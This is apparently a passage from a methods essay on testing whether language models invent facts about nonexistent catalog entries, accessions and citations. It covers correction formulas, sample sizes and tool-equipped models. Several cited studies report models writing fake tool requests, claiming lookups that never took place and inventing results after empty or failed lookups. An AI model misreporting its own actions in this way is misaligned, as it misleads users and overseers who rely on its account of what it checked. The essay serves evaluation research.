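A reply that doubts whether the entry exists counts as a denial, because the same reply about a real protein would count as a false rejection. A reply that openly suggests the neighboring accession also counts as a denial, and is probably the most helpful kind.

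Silent substitution is dangerous because the answer may be entirely accurate, but about a different protein. Substitution is easier to recognize when the property is distinctive. Many stars have a magnitude of about 8, so a matching magnitude could be a coincidence, but a matching protein name probably isn't.

A substitution can also reveal a mistake in the test. Jung and Gonen looked for replies that described something whose name differed slightly from the invented one. In 327 replies, the new name existed in their text collection. They inspected 97 of these and judged that in 54 the two names were different spellings for the same thing, such as "constantflow element" and "constant flow element". In those cases, the model had described something real, so the item shouldn't have been in the test.

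If a model judges the replies, people need to check a sample of its scores, because it may be less reliable on fine distinctions. Dasu and colleagues' judge was reliable on outcomes, but it agreed with the human labeler on the kind of hallucination in only 67% of the 42 replies that both labeled as hallucinations.

### Correcting for mislabeled items

Some real items may still slip into the nonexistent set. If a share e of that set is real, the observed acceptance rate is

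observed = (1 − e)f + er,

where f is the true false acceptance rate and r is the rate at which the model accepts real items. Solving for f gives

f = (observed − er) / (1 − e).

Suppose that 5% of the "nonexistent" items are real and that the model accepts 20% of the whole set and 80% of known real items. Then

f = (0.20 − 0.05 × 0.80) / 0.95 = 0.16 / 0.95 ≈ 0.17.

The true false acceptance rate is about 17%, not 20%. Selectivity rises from 60 to about 63 points.

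The value of r should be measured on rare real items, because an entry that two lookups missed is probably obscure. If the model accepted only 40% of rare real items, the corrected rate would be about 19%.

The tester can estimate e by checking a random sample by hand. If 10 of 200 items are real, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%. Across that interval, the corrected rate in the first example falls from about 18% to 14%, so correcting the rate does not replace finding and removing the real items.

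Mislabeling matters most for models that rarely accept nonexistent items. With e at 5% and r at 80%, a model that never accepted a nonexistent item would still appear to accept 4% of them, so a tester couldn't tell it from a model that really accepts a few percent. If the formula gives a negative result, either chance has affected the counts or the values of e and r don't fit the mislabeled items. A closed list with a published set of gaps largely avoids these problems.

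### How many items to use

For an acceptance rate p measured on n items, the margin of error at the 95% level is approximately

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

With 400 items and a rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16/400) = 0.039, or about four percentage points either way. Halving the margin would require 1,600 items. With 100 items, the margin would be about eight points, so a tester who splits 400 near misses among four methods can detect only large differences between the methods.

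Selectivity has a wider margin of error because it combines two measurements. If a model accepts 20% of 400 nonexistent items and 80% of 400 real ones, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points.

Asking two questions about each of 400 codes doesn't give 800 independent results, since a model that gets a code wrong in one wording may well get it wrong in another. Dasu and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly resampling whole requests, with all their replies, and recalculating the rates. A tester can resample codes in the same way.

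Looking up 400 citations takes about seven minutes at CourtListener's limit of 60 a minute, but checking doubtful items by hand will take much longer.

### When the model can query the registry

Models can now query some registries themselves. O'Diah's *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener* describes a free connector that lets Claude and other assistants verify citations. A model with such a tool has much less need to know in advance where a list ends, so the test instead measures whether the model looks up the code, reads an empty result correctly and reports it.

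The tester needs a log of the model's tool requests, because a reply can mention a lookup that never took place. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an AI agent that advises on settings for 3D printing with metal powder. When the researchers removed its tools but left its instructions unchanged, the model wrote fake tool requests into its replies in 80.4% of runs. In 17.5%, it also invented the results, including a confidence interval. The instructions told it to use tools for every numerical answer, which probably encouraged the fake requests. Under neutral instructions the fake requests disappeared, but 90% of the answers to 505 prompts still contained predictions or recommendations that the model had no tool to calculate.

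The log and the reply together show where a failure occurred. The examples are invented and concern the unused number HIP 31077.

| Log | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | "Its magnitude is 8.4." | Invention without looking |
| No lookup | "I checked, and there is no such star." | Right about the star, false about the lookup |
| Lookup found no entry | "Its magnitude is 8.4." | Invention despite the result |
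| Lookup timed out | "There is no such star." | Failed lookup mistaken for a missing entry |
| Lookup found no entry | "The catalog has no such star." | Correct denial |

An overall rate would hide these differences. Suppose a model looks up 360 of 400 unissued codes and invents an answer for 18 of those 360. It also invents an answer for 20 of the 40 codes it doesn't look up. Its overall false acceptance rate is 9.5%, but more than half of its errors come from the 10% of codes it didn't look up.

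A general search tool may not help. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without Wikipedia search. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered abstention on false-premise questions from 69.6% to 60.7%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B. The average for the other eight fell from 67.8% to 64.1%. Models abstained more when the search results included evidence against an answer, and a registry can supply such evidence by returning "no such entry".

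The study of skill names also suggests that the source matters more than the ability to search. Most of the systems Yuan and colleagues tested could search the web, yet on average 43.1% of the different skill names the systems recommended to real developers didn't exist. In a separate comparison, giving models retrieved text to base their answers on cut the rate from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best-protected system named the right skill only about one time in six, so a test with tools still needs real items.

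### Reading an empty result

An empty result can mean that the entry doesn't exist, that the model put the query in the wrong form or that the lookup failed.

Some models still answer when a search tool reports that it found nothing reliable. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested this with 557 real questions after removing the relevant articles from the search index. Two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on average 24% of the time when the tool returned ordinary, irrelevant results, and 84% when it reported finding nothing reliable. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, abstention rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. Those two usually answered from memory and were right on 39% of all the questions.

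When an article is missing, answering from memory can be reasonable because the fact is still true. But a model can't recall a correct magnitude for a star number that nobody ever assigned. The experiment doesn't show whether Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 would also ignore an empty result from a registry.

The wording of the tool's result also affects how often a model abstains. On one of the two question sets, Haiku 4.5 abstained 25% of the time after an empty list and 34% after a message explaining that the index might lack the information. When the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown", it abstained 70% of the time. A tester should therefore publish the exact text that the tool returns.

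Failed lookups are a separate risk. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash query fictional company databases that never returned a usable value. The model gave a false answer or a false reason for not answering 14.1% of the time. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, 8.1% when it reported success but returned no data, and 45.3% when the value was blacked out. The overall rate fell to 0.87% when the model had to begin its reply with a line marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED".

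A registry test needs three labels: "found", "no entry" and "lookup failed". Sethi and colleagues counted an empty result as a failure, which made sense for a bank balance that the database should have contained. But in a closed registry, an empty result means that the lookup succeeded and found no entry. Because the extra line changes how a model behaves, the tester should also run the questions without it.

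Models can also make the opposite error and deny that something real exists after a badly worded query. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used live commercial databases, one of which returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president". In 94 test conversations that ended with an empty result of this kind, models told the user that nothing existed 41% of the time and invented a figure 12% of the time. They tried another term in only 11 conversations, each time without success. The researchers are affiliated with the company that provided access to the databases, but the finding reflects badly on the company's suppliers, so the company gains little from it.

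The same thing could happen with a secondary UniProt accession such as A4PHN1 if a model searched only primary accessions. The test should include real items like this and some lookups that the tester deliberately makes fail. When a lookup fails, the model should say it couldn't check, whether or not the entry exists.

A model can give a false report even when the information it receives is correct. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), models answered questions about a collection of documents. When the documents didn't contain the requested fact, GLM-4.5 invented an answer 2.1% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 38.8% of the time.

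### Do people ask about unissued codes?

Few people will ever ask a chatbot about HIP 31077, but a high false acceptance rate on such numbers can still matter because people make mistakes when they copy codes. *Playing CHESS with stars* (2025) describes a program that checks the star names in telescope files against SIMBAD, partly to detect typing errors. The old briefs that Liu and colleagues studied also contained wrong volume numbers.

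Models also produce nonexistent codes, which can end up in a document that another model reads. *PRAXIS* (2026), a system of AI agents for biological research, checks UniProt accessions, HGNC symbols and other identifiers before using them. It classifies each one as usable, repairable or unsafe, and blocks the unsafe ones or sends them to a person.

Mistyping one digit of a Hipparcos number, however, nearly always gives the number of another real star. The user gets an answer about the wrong star, and a test of unissued numbers can't measure that. A misspelled bacterial name or a wrong page number in a citation is much more likely to match nothing. The objection is therefore strong for gaps in the Hipparcos numbers and weaker for names and citations. The gaps are still useful for testing whether a model invents data, but names and citations are better for estimating how often ordinary mistakes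 lead to false answers.

Such an estimate also requires knowing how often people ask about things that don't exist. If one question in 1,000 contained an unissued code and a model accepted 20% of those codes, two questions in 10,000 would get a false answer for this reason. Chatbot companies can best measure how often unissued codes appear, by checking the codes in users' questions against the registries.
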